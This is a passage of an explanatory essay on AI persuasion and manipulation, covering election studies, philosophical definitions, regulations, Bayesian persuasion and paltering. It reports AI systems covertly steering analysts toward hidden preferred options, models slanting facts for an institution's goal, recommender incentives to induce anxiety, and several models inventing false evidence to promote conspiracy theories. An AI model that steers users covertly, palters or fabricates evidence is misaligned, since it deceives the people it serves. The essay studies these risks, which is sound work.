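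Reddit later let the moderators release an archive of the comments. *How Far Did They Go?*, a study of that archive, examines how the accounts performed their identities, signalled authority and aligned themselves with the people they addressed. This kind of analysis can identify the tactics the accounts used, but it can't establish which tactics persuaded anyone.

### The case that the danger is overstated

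Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts the laboratory results but doubts they will matter much in practice. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and says that getting people's attention and changing views they already hold are difficult. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) similarly predicts that most people will go on consuming little political news and that AI will mostly reinforce their existing habits.

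Simon supports his argument with a cost estimate. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots with human persuasion on political issues such as whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. They found no consistent evidence that the chatbots were more persuasive. They also estimated that AI persuasion costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving is modest for a technology that can hold thousands of conversations a day for almost nothing, presumably because most of the money goes on finding people to talk to.

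However, the estimate depends on how persuasive the chatbot is. If it costs $3 to start a conversation and one conversation in 20 succeeds, each persuaded voter costs $60. If a better model succeeds in one conversation in ten, that falls to $30, even though starting a conversation still costs $3. So the cost of getting voters' attention limits what AI persuasion can achieve, but improvements in the models still matter.

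In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency can use a persuader better than any human, the effects should be visible in the world by now. He finds no evidence of them. He adds that persuasion is one of the few "fuzzy" tasks, those where success is hard to score, for which researchers can compare test results with real events. If progress in the tests doesn't carry over to real persuasion, he reasons, progress on other tests may not carry over to other fuzzy work, such as AI research.

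The 2026 midterms provide some support for Tadepalli. According to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections*, spending on AI-generated ads rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to over $187 million. Abdul El-Sayed and James Talarico, two Democrats whom these ads attacked, still won. Three China-linked groups of accounts on X drew most of their attention from within their own circles.

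But an election has no control group, so we can't tell whether El-Sayed and Talarico would have won by more without the advertisements. The advertisements were also videos rather than conversations. Experts told CNA that some foreign operations may have gone unnoticed. Chatbot conversations are even harder to observe because, as Daily Maverick's *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (2026) points out, only the user sees them. The lack of visible effects is good evidence that AI has not swung millions of votes, but much weaker evidence against small or private effects.

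### Close elections and large providers

Small effects can decide a close election. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million. Under the assumptions in the table, if six million voters were texted, over 900 would end up switching candidates. Each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so the margin would change by more than 1,800. If both campaigns used the same technology, though, much of the effect would cancel out. The danger is greatest when one side has a much better persuader or much better access to voters.

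A company with a popular chatbot has that kind of access without paying for attention, because its users come to it. If Kalla's covert effect of 1 point is real, the same effect among 100 million users would change a million people's answers. An open conversation is far more persuasive, but if a campaign got Vector's response rate, the 21-point effect would shift the average among everyone invited by only about 0.25 points. The campaign would need nearly 5 per cent of them to accept a conversation to match the covert chatbot. Kalla's results are therefore more reassuring about campaigns than about chatbot companies.

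A company might not be able to do this unnoticed. Princeton researchers audited ChatGPT around the midterms by sending questions through users' own accounts (CITP Blog, *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for*, 2026). Before the election, ChatGPT named a better-matching candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to people who stated a priority and asked how to vote. Its answers leaned slightly towards the user's own side, the opposite of what Kalla's covert chatbot did.

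About a week after the election, the AI system named a candidate in 34 of 616 answers. Before the vote, 78 per cent of its answers to such questions cited Democracy Works, an official source of voting information, and afterwards none did. The researchers had put the questions into the past tense, which may explain part of the change. Still, a provider can within days change what all its users see, and 167 volunteers were enough for outsiders to notice this change. An instruction to argue covertly about one policy might be harder to detect, especially if it applied only to some users.

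### Influence on a few decision-makers

Mass studies measure averages, so they aren't designed to show whether an AI could influence a particular minister or judge. An experiment by Anthropic, Claude's developer, came closer to this situation. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Russian-language news report, describes how 50 professional analysts used Claude Code to evaluate an advice programme for farmers. They had to make four technical choices, each between two defensible options. A coin toss decided which option the AI would favour, and the analysts didn't know that it favoured either. The AI had to argue persuasively without distorting the data, and to concede if the evidence supported the other option.

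The analysts chose the AI's option 86 per cent of the time, compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected by chance from the coin toss. They switched in 60 per cent of cases when the AI opposed their existing view, and in 6 per cent when it agreed. Most of them (77 per cent) used the AI's arguments in at least one answer, but only 15 per cent acknowledged doing so.

The AI had less influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured expanding the programme, 54 per cent of the analysts did too, compared with 36 per cent when it opposed expansion. With only 50 people, that difference could be due to chance. Anthropic's researchers had also deliberately strengthened the AI's preferences, so its influence in ordinary work may be weaker.

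This AI concealed its aim, as Kalla's chatbot did, but it had a much easier task. The analysts had brought it the decision it was trying to influence, they had to reach an answer, and many had no firm opinion about statistical methods. An official who asks an AI to help draft a policy is in a similar position. The experiment didn't test officials, who may have political commitments and colleagues who check their work, but it suggests that a small effect on the public doesn't reliably indicate the effect on people who use AI to make decisions.

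### Companions

Some people give a chatbot far more attention than a political campaign could buy. According to Harvard Gazette's *When lonely hearts turn to AI* (2026), one study found that over a quarter of US adults use chatbots for personal, emotional or social purposes, as do nearly 40 per cent of those under 50. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School has found that people feel less lonely after talking to a chatbot designed to be caring and friendly, but the relief is temporary, which may bring them back. The psychologist Anat Perry worries that such a chatbot always takes the user's side, whereas a friend will sometimes tell them to apologise.

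These findings concern loneliness, so they don't show that companions can change people's beliefs. They do suggest that a companion would face fewer obstacles than Kalla's chatbot. The user returns by choice, raises personal subjects without prompting, and may have nobody else to offer a second opinion. Daily Maverick describes a hypothetical nurse who has told her employer's AI platform about her burnout, divorce and debts. When the hospital is short of staff and offers extra shifts at reduced pay, she asks the AI whether to take them.

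Kalla's experiment lasted eight weeks, but a case like hers might not show up in its average. If one user in a hundred shifted by 85 points and nobody else shifted, the average would move by less than one point. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to follow isolated users separately, for months. A direct test would mean trying to change lonely people's beliefs without telling them, which would raise the same objections as the experiment on Reddit.

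## When does influence become manipulation?

A hospital's chatbot that talks an exhausted nurse into extra shifts might be manipulating her, or it might be giving her sound advice that happens to suit her employer. We need a definition of manipulation to tell which. Most philosophers distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion and from coercion, which leaves someone only one acceptable option, but they disagree about what makes manipulation different.

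Four cases show the disagreement. The first comes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a holiday in New York, which her father, Mike, thinks is too dangerous. He keeps telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes. He openly wants her to feel guilty and believes that she should. She cancels the trip. In the second case, an insurance adviser tells a client that he bought the same policy for his own children. He has no children, but the client needs the policy and is better off with it.

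The third case is a video site's recommender system, which chooses what each user sees next. Its training rewarded viewing time, and it has learned to start people on long series because they dislike giving up on something they have already watched for hours. Nobody at the company planned this. In the fourth case, a health ministry prints photographs of diseased lungs on cigarette packets. The danger is real, and smokers already know about it. The ministry chose photographs to frighten them.

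### Five accounts

One common idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this means producing behaviour without any deliberation, as people often imagine subliminal advertising does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this is too strict, since even the victim of a guilt trip deliberates. A looser version counts any non-rational influence on deliberation. That includes the guilt trip and the recommender, but also the cigarette packets, and even asking someone to imagine how they would feel in another person's place. We could reply that some appeals to emotion are rational, but deciding which ones is close to the original question. Neither version easily covers the adviser's lie, because the client reasons normally from a false premise.

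Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, offers a way to tell which appeals to emotion are manipulative. He describes belief, desire and emotion as levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what a person thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should fit the facts and draw attention to what matters most. Manipulating someone means trying to move these levers away from their ideal settings. In one of Noggle's examples, Jack and Jill are arguing about whose family to visit for the holidays. Jack reminds Jill that her employer may soon lay people off, hoping that anxiety will make her give in. Her anxiety is reasonable, but it has nothing to do with the decision.

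By this standard, the adviser's lie is manipulation, even though it helps the client. The photographs aren't, as long as the fear they cause is in proportion to the danger. Whether the guilt trip is manipulation depends on whose ideals count. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, treats Noggle's theory as the most significant of the theories that focus on the influencer. On that theory, Mike isn't manipulating Janice, because he thinks guilt is the right response. Other philosophers judge the case by whether guilt really is the right response. Noggle's theory has the odd consequence that a fanatic can't manipulate anyone by spreading fears he shares. Their version avoids this, and it may also suit language models better, because it doesn't depend on what the influencer believes.

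In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) distinguish manipulation from other influence by whether the target is aware of it. They imagine someone who loves martinis but shouldn't drink, and two groups of her friends. The first group openly parades martinis in front of her. The second secretly arranges for her to see articles about the calories in alcohol, and she decides not to drink. Only the second group manipulates her, even though it leads her to the better decision, because she can't take its plan into account when making up her mind. The adviser's lie is manipulation for the same reason. The guilt trip isn't, because if Janice can't resist it, Mike has coerced her, and if she can, she has merely acted on a bad reason.

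In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk replies that people can be fully aware of an influence and still be its victims. His example is Zaire, a marketing expert approaching thirty who has no plans for children. She knows why she keeps seeing advertisements for baby products, but they still make her doubt her decision. Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to be hidden, a salesman who plays on a buyer's pride stops manipulating him once the buyer sees through it. Susser and colleagues can accept this, because they use "manipulate" as most people use "deceive", only for attempts that succeed. They can still blame the salesman for trying. Zaire's case is harder for them to explain.

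A fourth account treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King imagine a doctor who makes clear he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced he needs it, but takes it to stay on good terms. This account fits the guilt trip well and the other three cases badly. But most of its supporters claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation, so trickery could be another. It's then hard to say what the two have in common. In a 2025 book, Noggle suggests that both work by inducing mistakes, because people who give in to pressure act against their better judgement. Others, including Shlomo Cohen, doubt that any definition will cover every case.

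Klenk himself proposes that manipulators are indifferent to reasons. On his account, someone acts manipulatively if he tries to get a person to do, think or feel something without caring whether his method will reveal any reasons she has for it. Klenk first called this "carelessness", but explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that the word made manipulators sound lazy, when many plan carefully. They may also care about the person. The adviser knows that his client has good reasons to buy the policy, but he would have told the story about his children whether or not it helped her see those reasons.

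| Account | Open guilt trip | Benevolent lie | Recommender | Frightening photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-rational influence | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| Trickery (Noggle) | No, if Mike thinks guilt is appropriate | Yes | No, because nobody is trying to mislead | No, if the fear fits the danger |
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | No | Yes | No, because nobody intends to hide anything | No |
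| Pressure | Yes | No | No | No |
| Indifference (Klenk) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the system or the company has the aim | Depends on why the ministry chose them |

No case gets the same verdict on all five accounts. Klenk's is the broadest, and he accepts that it makes a great deal of ordinary selling manipulative. He doesn't see this as a problem because he thinks manipulation isn't always wrong. The drawback is that calling something manipulation is no longer an accusation. His account also makes manipulation hard to recognise from the outside. Two ministries could print the same photograph, one because it helps smokers grasp the danger and the other because it scares them, and only the second would be manipulating anyone.

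### Does a manipulator need intentions?

Mike, the adviser and the ministry all know what they are trying to do, whereas the recommender may not be trying to do anything. But people can apparently manipulate without consciously intending to. The philosopher Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her, which makes them feel guilty, though she doesn't consciously mean it to. Marcia Baron argues that to manipulate someone, it's enough to want one's way and be reckless about how one gets it.

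The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers an algorithm that tries out different notifications and layouts and keeps whichever ones make people buy more or stay longer. We could say that the algorithm manipulates people because manipulation requires no intention, or that manipulation does require intention and so the algorithm manipulates nobody. We could also say that it manipulates people only in a looser sense, or that its designers are responsible because they did not take enough care to prevent it. Blaming the designers usefully puts responsibility on people who can change the algorithm, but it doesn't settle which influences they should have prevented. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* instead distinguishes accidental from non-accidental influence. The algorithm's influence is not accidental, since its training selected for it.

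*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines four features that a definition of manipulation might use, without settling on one definition: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. In the paper's sense, a system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would have increased its reward in training. Researchers can look for incentives by drawing a diagram of what affects what. If a path leads from the system's actions through the user's state of mind to the reward, the system has an incentive to change that state of mind.

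Whether a recommender learns to manipulate users can depend on how much of their future viewing its reward counts. Suppose a calm video would hold a user for 10 minutes today, and she would watch for another 10 tomorrow. An alarming video would hold her for only 8 minutes today but leave her so anxious that she would watch for 15 tomorrow. Training that rewards each choice by that day's viewing alone favors the calm video, by 10 minutes to 8. Training that rewards the two-day total favors the alarming one, by 23 to 20, but only because it makes her anxious. Carroll and colleagues note that large platforms seemed to be considering longer-term rewards, partly to reduce clickbait. Such rewards could encourage a slower kind of manipulation that is harder to detect.

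A language model rewarded in training for winning people's approval has an incentive to win it by any available means, including manipulation. It can also learn manipulation by imitating its training data, so checking only what it is rewarded for may not be enough.

A system with an incentive might never act on it, perhaps because it never learns that alarming videos advance its objective. Carroll and colleagues therefore also consider intent, which they say a system has if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This doesn't require consciousness. One sign of intent would be that the system adapts to keep its influence. For example, if users learned to abandon long series and the recommender began to exploit their reluctance to lose a viewing streak instead, its behaviour would look planned. Without intent, the definition would be too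 broad, because a system that showed someone a harmful video just once, while trying out options at random, could count as a manipulator.

The other two features are also difficult to measure. People may be wrong about what influenced them, and asking whether a system changed their behaviour can prompt them to say yes. To measure harm, researchers need to know how someone would have changed without the system, which for a recommender could mean with a random feed, a competitor's feed or no feed at all. Some researchers avoid the problem by treating all intentional influence as manipulation, but that would include a program that orders mathematics exercises to help pupils learn.

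Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. They call an influence persuasion if the person knows about it and accepts it, and coercion if the person knows about it but doesn't accept it. "Coercion" seems too strong for Mike's guilt trip, since Janice could have gone to New York anyway.

The choice of definition can change how much manipulation an experiment finds. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from her. By this definition, Gemini 3 Pro was trying to manipulate people in both AI groups of the Google DeepMind study, since both prompts gave it a hidden goal. The study's researchers counted manipulative techniques instead, and found far more manipulation in one group than in the other.

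### What the written rules prohibit

Regulators and AI companies have had to choose their own definitions. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate clause covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

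The word "purposefully" seems to require an intention. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written while the Act was still a draft, connects the word with intent in Carroll and colleagues' sense, which doesn't require a system to reason as a human does. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the ban can cover a system that learned manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it to. The guidelines don't bind courts, but a court that followed them could find the recommender in the third case illegal if it did enough harm. A chatbot that told the adviser's lie would probably not break this rule, because the client is better off.

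Such a lie may still cause what Google DeepMind researchers call process harm. In a 2024 paper on persuasive AI, Seliem El-Sayed and colleagues distinguished this harm, which comes from the way the AI influences people, from outcome harm, which comes from what people end up believing or doing. The client suffers no outcome harm, but the adviser has taken away her chance to judge the policy on its merits.

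Google DeepMind's safety framework focuses on outcomes. In September 2025, the company added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially and systematically in high-stakes situations, where one could reasonably expect severe, large-scale harm. A chatbot that made its users feel guilty about trivial things would do process harm, meaning harm from the manipulative method itself, but would fall far below this threshold.

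OpenAI has moved in the opposite direction. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from 2023, listed persuasion among the dangerous capabilities that the company would track in new models. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in April 2025 and said it would deal with the risk through its rules for models and users, and by investigating misuse. The framework no longer committed OpenAI to grading how persuasive each new model was, although manipulation remained unacceptable.

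The 2025 versions of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for its models, prohibit a model from steering users in pursuit of the model's own agenda, whether by psychological manipulation, by concealing relevant facts or by emphasising some views and leaving out others. This rule is closest to the philosophical account of manipulation as hidden influence. An agenda that comes from the company using the model is a different problem and may be more common in practice.

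Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, combines several of the accounts. Claude should change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments, and should not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's rational agency. It may appeal to emotions when the appeal is accurate and relevant, which is close to Noggle's ideal and would probably allow the cigarette photographs. Claude should also not tell white lies, so the adviser's story would break Anthropic's rules even if it were legal. The constitution doesn't establish whether models follow these rules.

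### The disclosure test

Anthropic's constitution also states that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. This is a version of the disclosure test, which checks whether an influence would survive being openly described to the person. An adviser could easily say, "I'm showing you these figures because I think you need cover," but could hardly say, "I bring up your father whenever you hesitate, because it makes you more likely to sign."

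It isn't obvious how much he would have to describe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has asked whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarettes must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues think not, because most people can see that the health authorities are using fear to discourage smoking. But suppose the alcohol industry had bribed officials to print the warnings, hoping that smokers would turn to drink. The warnings and their effect on smokers would be the same, yet the public would rightly feel manipulated. A useful description must therefore include the aim as well as the method.

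Some manipulation passes the test. Mike's guilt trip and the advertisements that Zaire sees both work in the open. The chatbots in Lin and colleagues' election study also persuaded people openly, but the participants didn't know which claims were false, so influence can depend on deception even when its aim is disclosed.

The test can also condemn harmless influence. Cohen points out that people often use non-rational means to soothe someone's insecurities and make a social occasion easier. A host might seat a shy guest next to someone talkative, but explaining this to the guest could make her more self-conscious. Disclosure can also weaken honest persuasion. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that a warning about bias made ChatGPT less effective at correcting misconceptions.

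This makes disclosure hard to test as a remedy. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes an interface that discloses manipulation to users, and uses changes in their beliefs to judge whether it protects them. If their beliefs change less, the interface may have protected them from manipulation, or it may have made them suspicious of good arguments as well.

Another weakness of Anthropic's version of the test is that it depends on what the influencer is comfortable with. Mike is comfortable making Janice feel guilty, and a model that treated guilt trips as acceptable would be too. An adviser who had told his client only facts would also be comfortable with his influence.

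## Can people be steered with true statements alone?

An adviser who tells a client only facts still chooses which facts she hears. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that even a careful listener can't always correct for this. In its main example, a prosecutor doubles his conviction rate even though the judge reasons perfectly, hears no lies and knows the prosecutor's aim.

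### The prosecutor's investigation

The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and thinks convicting an innocent person is as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. (At exactly 0.5 she has no preference, and in the model she convicts.) At the start, both put the probability at 0.3. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate, and the law requires him to report the full result.

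If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge still puts the probability of guilt at 0.3 and acquits everyone. If he orders a test that settles the question, she convicts the guilty, who are 30 per cent of defendants.

He does best with a test that settles only part of the question. Suppose, to make the numbers concrete, that the culprit left blood at the scene, and that three people in seven have the same blood type. A guilty defendant always matches, and an innocent one matches with probability 3/7. For 100 defendants, the results are:

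| | Match | No match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Innocent | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Half of those who match are guilty, so a match raises the probability of guilt to 0.5 and the judge convicts. She convicts 60 out of 100 defendants, although she knows that 70 of the 100 are innocent.

The figure of 3/7 comes from the judge's threshold. If innocent people match with probability x, the probability of guilt after a match is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x). This is at least 0.5 only if 0.7x is at most 0.3, which means x is at most 3/7. With a more common blood type, a match would no longer convince the judge, and she would acquit everyone. A match on a rarer type would still convince her, but fewer innocent people would match.

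No other investigation would do better. A rational judge's beliefs after seeing the evidence must average to the belief she started with, because if she could predict which way the evidence would change her belief, she should have changed it already. Here the average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. She convicts only if her belief is at least 0.5, so she can convict at most 0.3 / 0.5 = 60 per cent of the time.

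Rationality therefore fixes the judge's average belief, but not how often her belief reaches the threshold for conviction. The prosecutor makes her just sure enough to convict in as many cases as possible. In the remaining cases he lets her become certain of innocence. He loses no convictions by doing so, because she would have acquitted those defendants anyway. The method depends on her having to choose between two verdicts. If she instead imposed a fine in proportion to the probability of guilt, the average fine would be the same whatever he investigated.

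The judge gains nothing from the blood test. If she acquitted everyone, she would be right about the 70 innocent defendants. With the test, she is right about all 30 guilty defendants and 40 of the innocent ones, which is also 70. The only difference is that her 30 mistakes now send innocent people to prison instead of letting guilty people go free. A conclusive test would have given her the right verdict every time.

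The example assumes that the prosecutor can't hide a result he dislikes, which Kamenica and Gentzkow think is often realistic. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) that prosecutors must disclose important evidence that favours the accused. Tobacco companies that commission outside studies of smoking may find it hard to suppress the results, but they can limit how precise the studies are.

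### Withheld facts

Withholding a known fact is a different method, and a rational listener can sometimes defeat it. In a 1981 model by the economist Paul Milgrom, the speaker cannot lie but can leave facts out. Milgrom showed that a sceptical listener will infer the worst from silence, so the speaker gains nothing by it.

Suppose five insurers pay out on 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 per cent of claims. Each knows its own figure and can prove it for free. If none of them published, a client would assume the average, 70 per cent, so the insurers at 80 and 90 gain by publishing. The average among the silent ones is now 60, so the insurer at 70 publishes as well. That lowers the average to 55, and the insurer at 60 publishes. Only the worst insurer has no reason to publish, and a client who follows this reasoning will assume that a silent insurer pays out on 50 per cent of claims.

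The argument holds only if the client knows that the insurer has the figure and would publish it if it were good. Publishing must cost little, and she must be able to rely on what the insurer publishes. She also has to think of the question.

An ordinary chatbot user rarely meets these conditions. She doesn't know which facts the model had available, or whether the company behind it wants her to reach a particular conclusion. A 300-word answer about insurance leaves out thousands of facts, nearly all of them for lack of space, so it would be absurd for her to assume the worst about each one. This makes it easy to mislead her by disclosing only the helpful facts, as o3 had to do to win Moore and colleagues' game.

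Although the judge is perfectly rational, she can't use Milgrom's reasoning against the prosecutor either. He doesn't know what a conclusive test would show, and he would order the blood test for any defendant, so she can't infer anything about this defendant from his choice. Similarly, an AI system that searches for documents before answering could report everything it found and still steer the user by choosing what to look for.

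Asking a direct question helps somewhat. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier experiment in which people negotiated the sale of a computer with a faulty hard drive. Sellers never mentioned the fault to buyers who didn't ask about problems. They were far more likely to admit it when asked directly, though some lied.

### Paltering

People can also answer a direct question with a statement that is true but misleading. Rogers and colleagues call this paltering, which they define as the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression. In their opening example, Bill Clinton was asked about Monica Lewinsky in January 1998 and replied that "there is not a sexual relationship". The relationship had ended months earlier, so the present tense made the statement accurate. Paltering differs from lying by omission because the speaker says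 something to create a false belief, rather than just leaving one uncorrected.

In one experiment, 550 people imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start in the past year. A buyer asked whether it had ever had problems. One group could either tell the truth or lie by saying that the car had never had problems. The other could either tell the truth or palter (mislead with true statements) by saying that the car drove smoothly and had started the week before in freezing weather. Telling the truth gave a 30 per cent chance of a $1 bonus, paltering 60 per cent and lying 80 per cent. Although paltering was less likely than lying to earn the bonus, 71 per cent of those who could palter did so, compared with 55 per cent of those who could lie. People also rated paltering as much more ethical than lying.

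The researchers tested how well paltering works by having 80 students negotiate face to face to sell land to a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers. The land was worth far more for commercial development than for housing, and the buyer intended to develop it commercially. When the students asked about the buyer's plans, the buyer told the truth, lied, or paltered by saying, "We have only ever developed residential property before."

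| Buyer's answer | Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | Lowest price sellers would accept | Buyer's honesty, rated after the truth came out (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

The palter worked nearly as well as the lie, and the difference could be due to chance. The sellers didn't sense anything wrong and trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally until they learned the truth. Their trust then fell sharply in both the buyers who had paltered and those who had lied. In later studies, people who paltered thought their behaviour was more ethical than their targets did. People also condemned a palter more strongly when it answered a direct question.

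In a separate survey of 184 executives, 52 per cent said they paltered in at least some of their negotiations, while 21 per cent said they told outright lies. The survey results need more caution than the experimental ones. Francesca Gino, one of the paper's five co-authors, has since been accused of falsifying data in other research, which she denies. On Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page where her collaborators record who handled the data, three of them say she was involved in collecting the data for this survey but not for the experiments.

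### Slanted facts from language models

Language models can palter too, and *Machine Bullshit* (2025) lists paltering among the ways their text can show disregard for the truth. Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, tested whether a goal alone is enough to slant how a model presents a fixed set of facts. They wrote 160 scenarios about a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product, each with three facts in favour and three against. Each of twelve model configurations summarised the facts twice, once under a neutral instruction and once in the role of an institution that wanted, for example, more people to sign up. The models given this role weren't told how to pursue the goal.

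The goal hardly affected which facts the models included. The largest change, in Llama 3.1 8B (2024), amounted to about one fact in every eleven summaries. But all twelve models put favourable facts earlier and described the evidence in more favourable language, such as "just $8,900" for a maximum cost of $8,900. Another language model scored each mention of a fact as +1 if the wording favoured the goal, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it worked against it. Scores for GPT-5.4 (early 2026) rose by 0.20 on average, as if one mention in five had changed from neutral to favourable. Scores for the other models rose by 0.15 to 0.30.

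A short summary has room for six facts, so there was little need to leave any out. The models might be more selective on a subject with hundreds of relevant facts. The study also didn't measure whether the slant changed anyone's decision.

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read about the 1919 Seattle General Strike and the 1968 student protests that led to Ethnic Studies departments. Some read Wikipedia's account, and others read a factually accurate summary by GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The readers then gave their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

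| Text | Average opinion |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, no political instruction | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 |

The summaries without a political instruction moved readers 0.10 points in the liberal direction compared with Wikipedia, or 0.14 standard deviations. This small effect was not significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately. Liberal framing moved all three groups, while conservative framing clearly moved only conservatives.

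The comparison with Wikipedia can't show which text was slanted. If Wikipedia's account leaned slightly to the right, a neutral summary would produce the same result. In further tests, though, GPT-4o tended to give liberal summaries of a wide range of similar events. The university's press release, AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, quotes the view that such effects could compound in people who often ask chatbots for facts. This remains a conjecture, because the experiment covered only two events and one sitting.

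Nobody had told GPT-4o to persuade readers with its ordinary summaries. If no one had picked a conclusion for readers to reach, the summaries influenced them without steering them. The readers may well have learned a lot, too. In two related experiments, reported in *Generating the Past*, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) found that people remembered more facts from AI summaries of history than from Wikipedia or expert blog posts, even when the summaries had a political slant. A reader can be right to feel well informed and still have absorbed the slant.

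### Conspiracy theories without lies

Those summaries were about real events. It should be harder to argue for something false with true statements, and Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested how much harder. Their four experiments had 3,996 American participants. Each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that argued either for it or against it. Fact-checking by another AI system rated 91 per cent of the theories in the first three experiments as false. Those experiments used versions of GPT-4o:

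| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for the theory (points) | Change when it argued against (points) | False claims when it argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, allowed to invent evidence | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard, allowed to invent evidence | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

When the model could lie, it was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at debunking them. Participants rated its arguments for the theories as stronger and more informative than its arguments against them. Telling the standard model to be accurate reduced its ability to mislead by over 60 per cent and did not significantly change its ability to debunk.

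However, part of this drop occurred because the model refused to argue for the theory in 15 per cent of these conversations, and often ended up arguing against it as it set out the facts. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. Where the model did argue for the theory, it kept 64 per cent of the standard version's effect, or between 7 and 8 points. Costello and colleagues describe this as paltering. The model could emphasise suggestive facts, leave out their context, or place true claims side by side to imply a false conclusion.

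About one claim in seventeen was still false, so this is not quite a test of true statements alone. The accuracy experiment was also exploratory, because the researchers had not registered it separately in advance. But in each of the three experiments, belief rose in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, by 5.1 points in the experiment with the accuracy instruction and by more than 10 in the other two.

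The fourth experiment gave leading models from 2025 and 2026 permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theories by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theories, so belief fell by 14.0 points. Claude was the most persuasive of the three that complied, even though 41 per cent of its claims were false, compared with over 80 per cent for Grok and Gemini. A higher proportion of false claims evidently doesn't make a model more convincing. This fits the earlier finding that persuasive models tend to be less accurate, but that their errors aren't necessarily what persuades people.

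Participants also wrote imaginary social media posts before and after these conversations. Debunking made them much less willing to share posts that supported the theory. Arguing for the theory had little effect on what they would share, though it did shift what they privately believed.

When a speaker has lied, a correction can undo the damage. One participant initially put the chance that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour at 49 per cent. That rose to 99 per cent after GPT-4o argued for the theory with invented evidence, then fell to 10 per cent after a second conversation that rebutted the false claims. On average, corrected participants also believed the theories less than they had at the start. Correction is much harder when every statement is true, because the fact-checker has to supply the missing context, which requires knowing what the speaker left out.

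### Explaining and steering

A rule that allowed only true statements would prevent much deception, but not all of it. No one could meet a requirement to tell the whole truth, because any finite answer leaves things out, and one that tried to include everything would hide the important facts among trivial ones. Selection can't be wrong in itself, so the difference between explaining and steering must lie in how the speaker chooses what to include.

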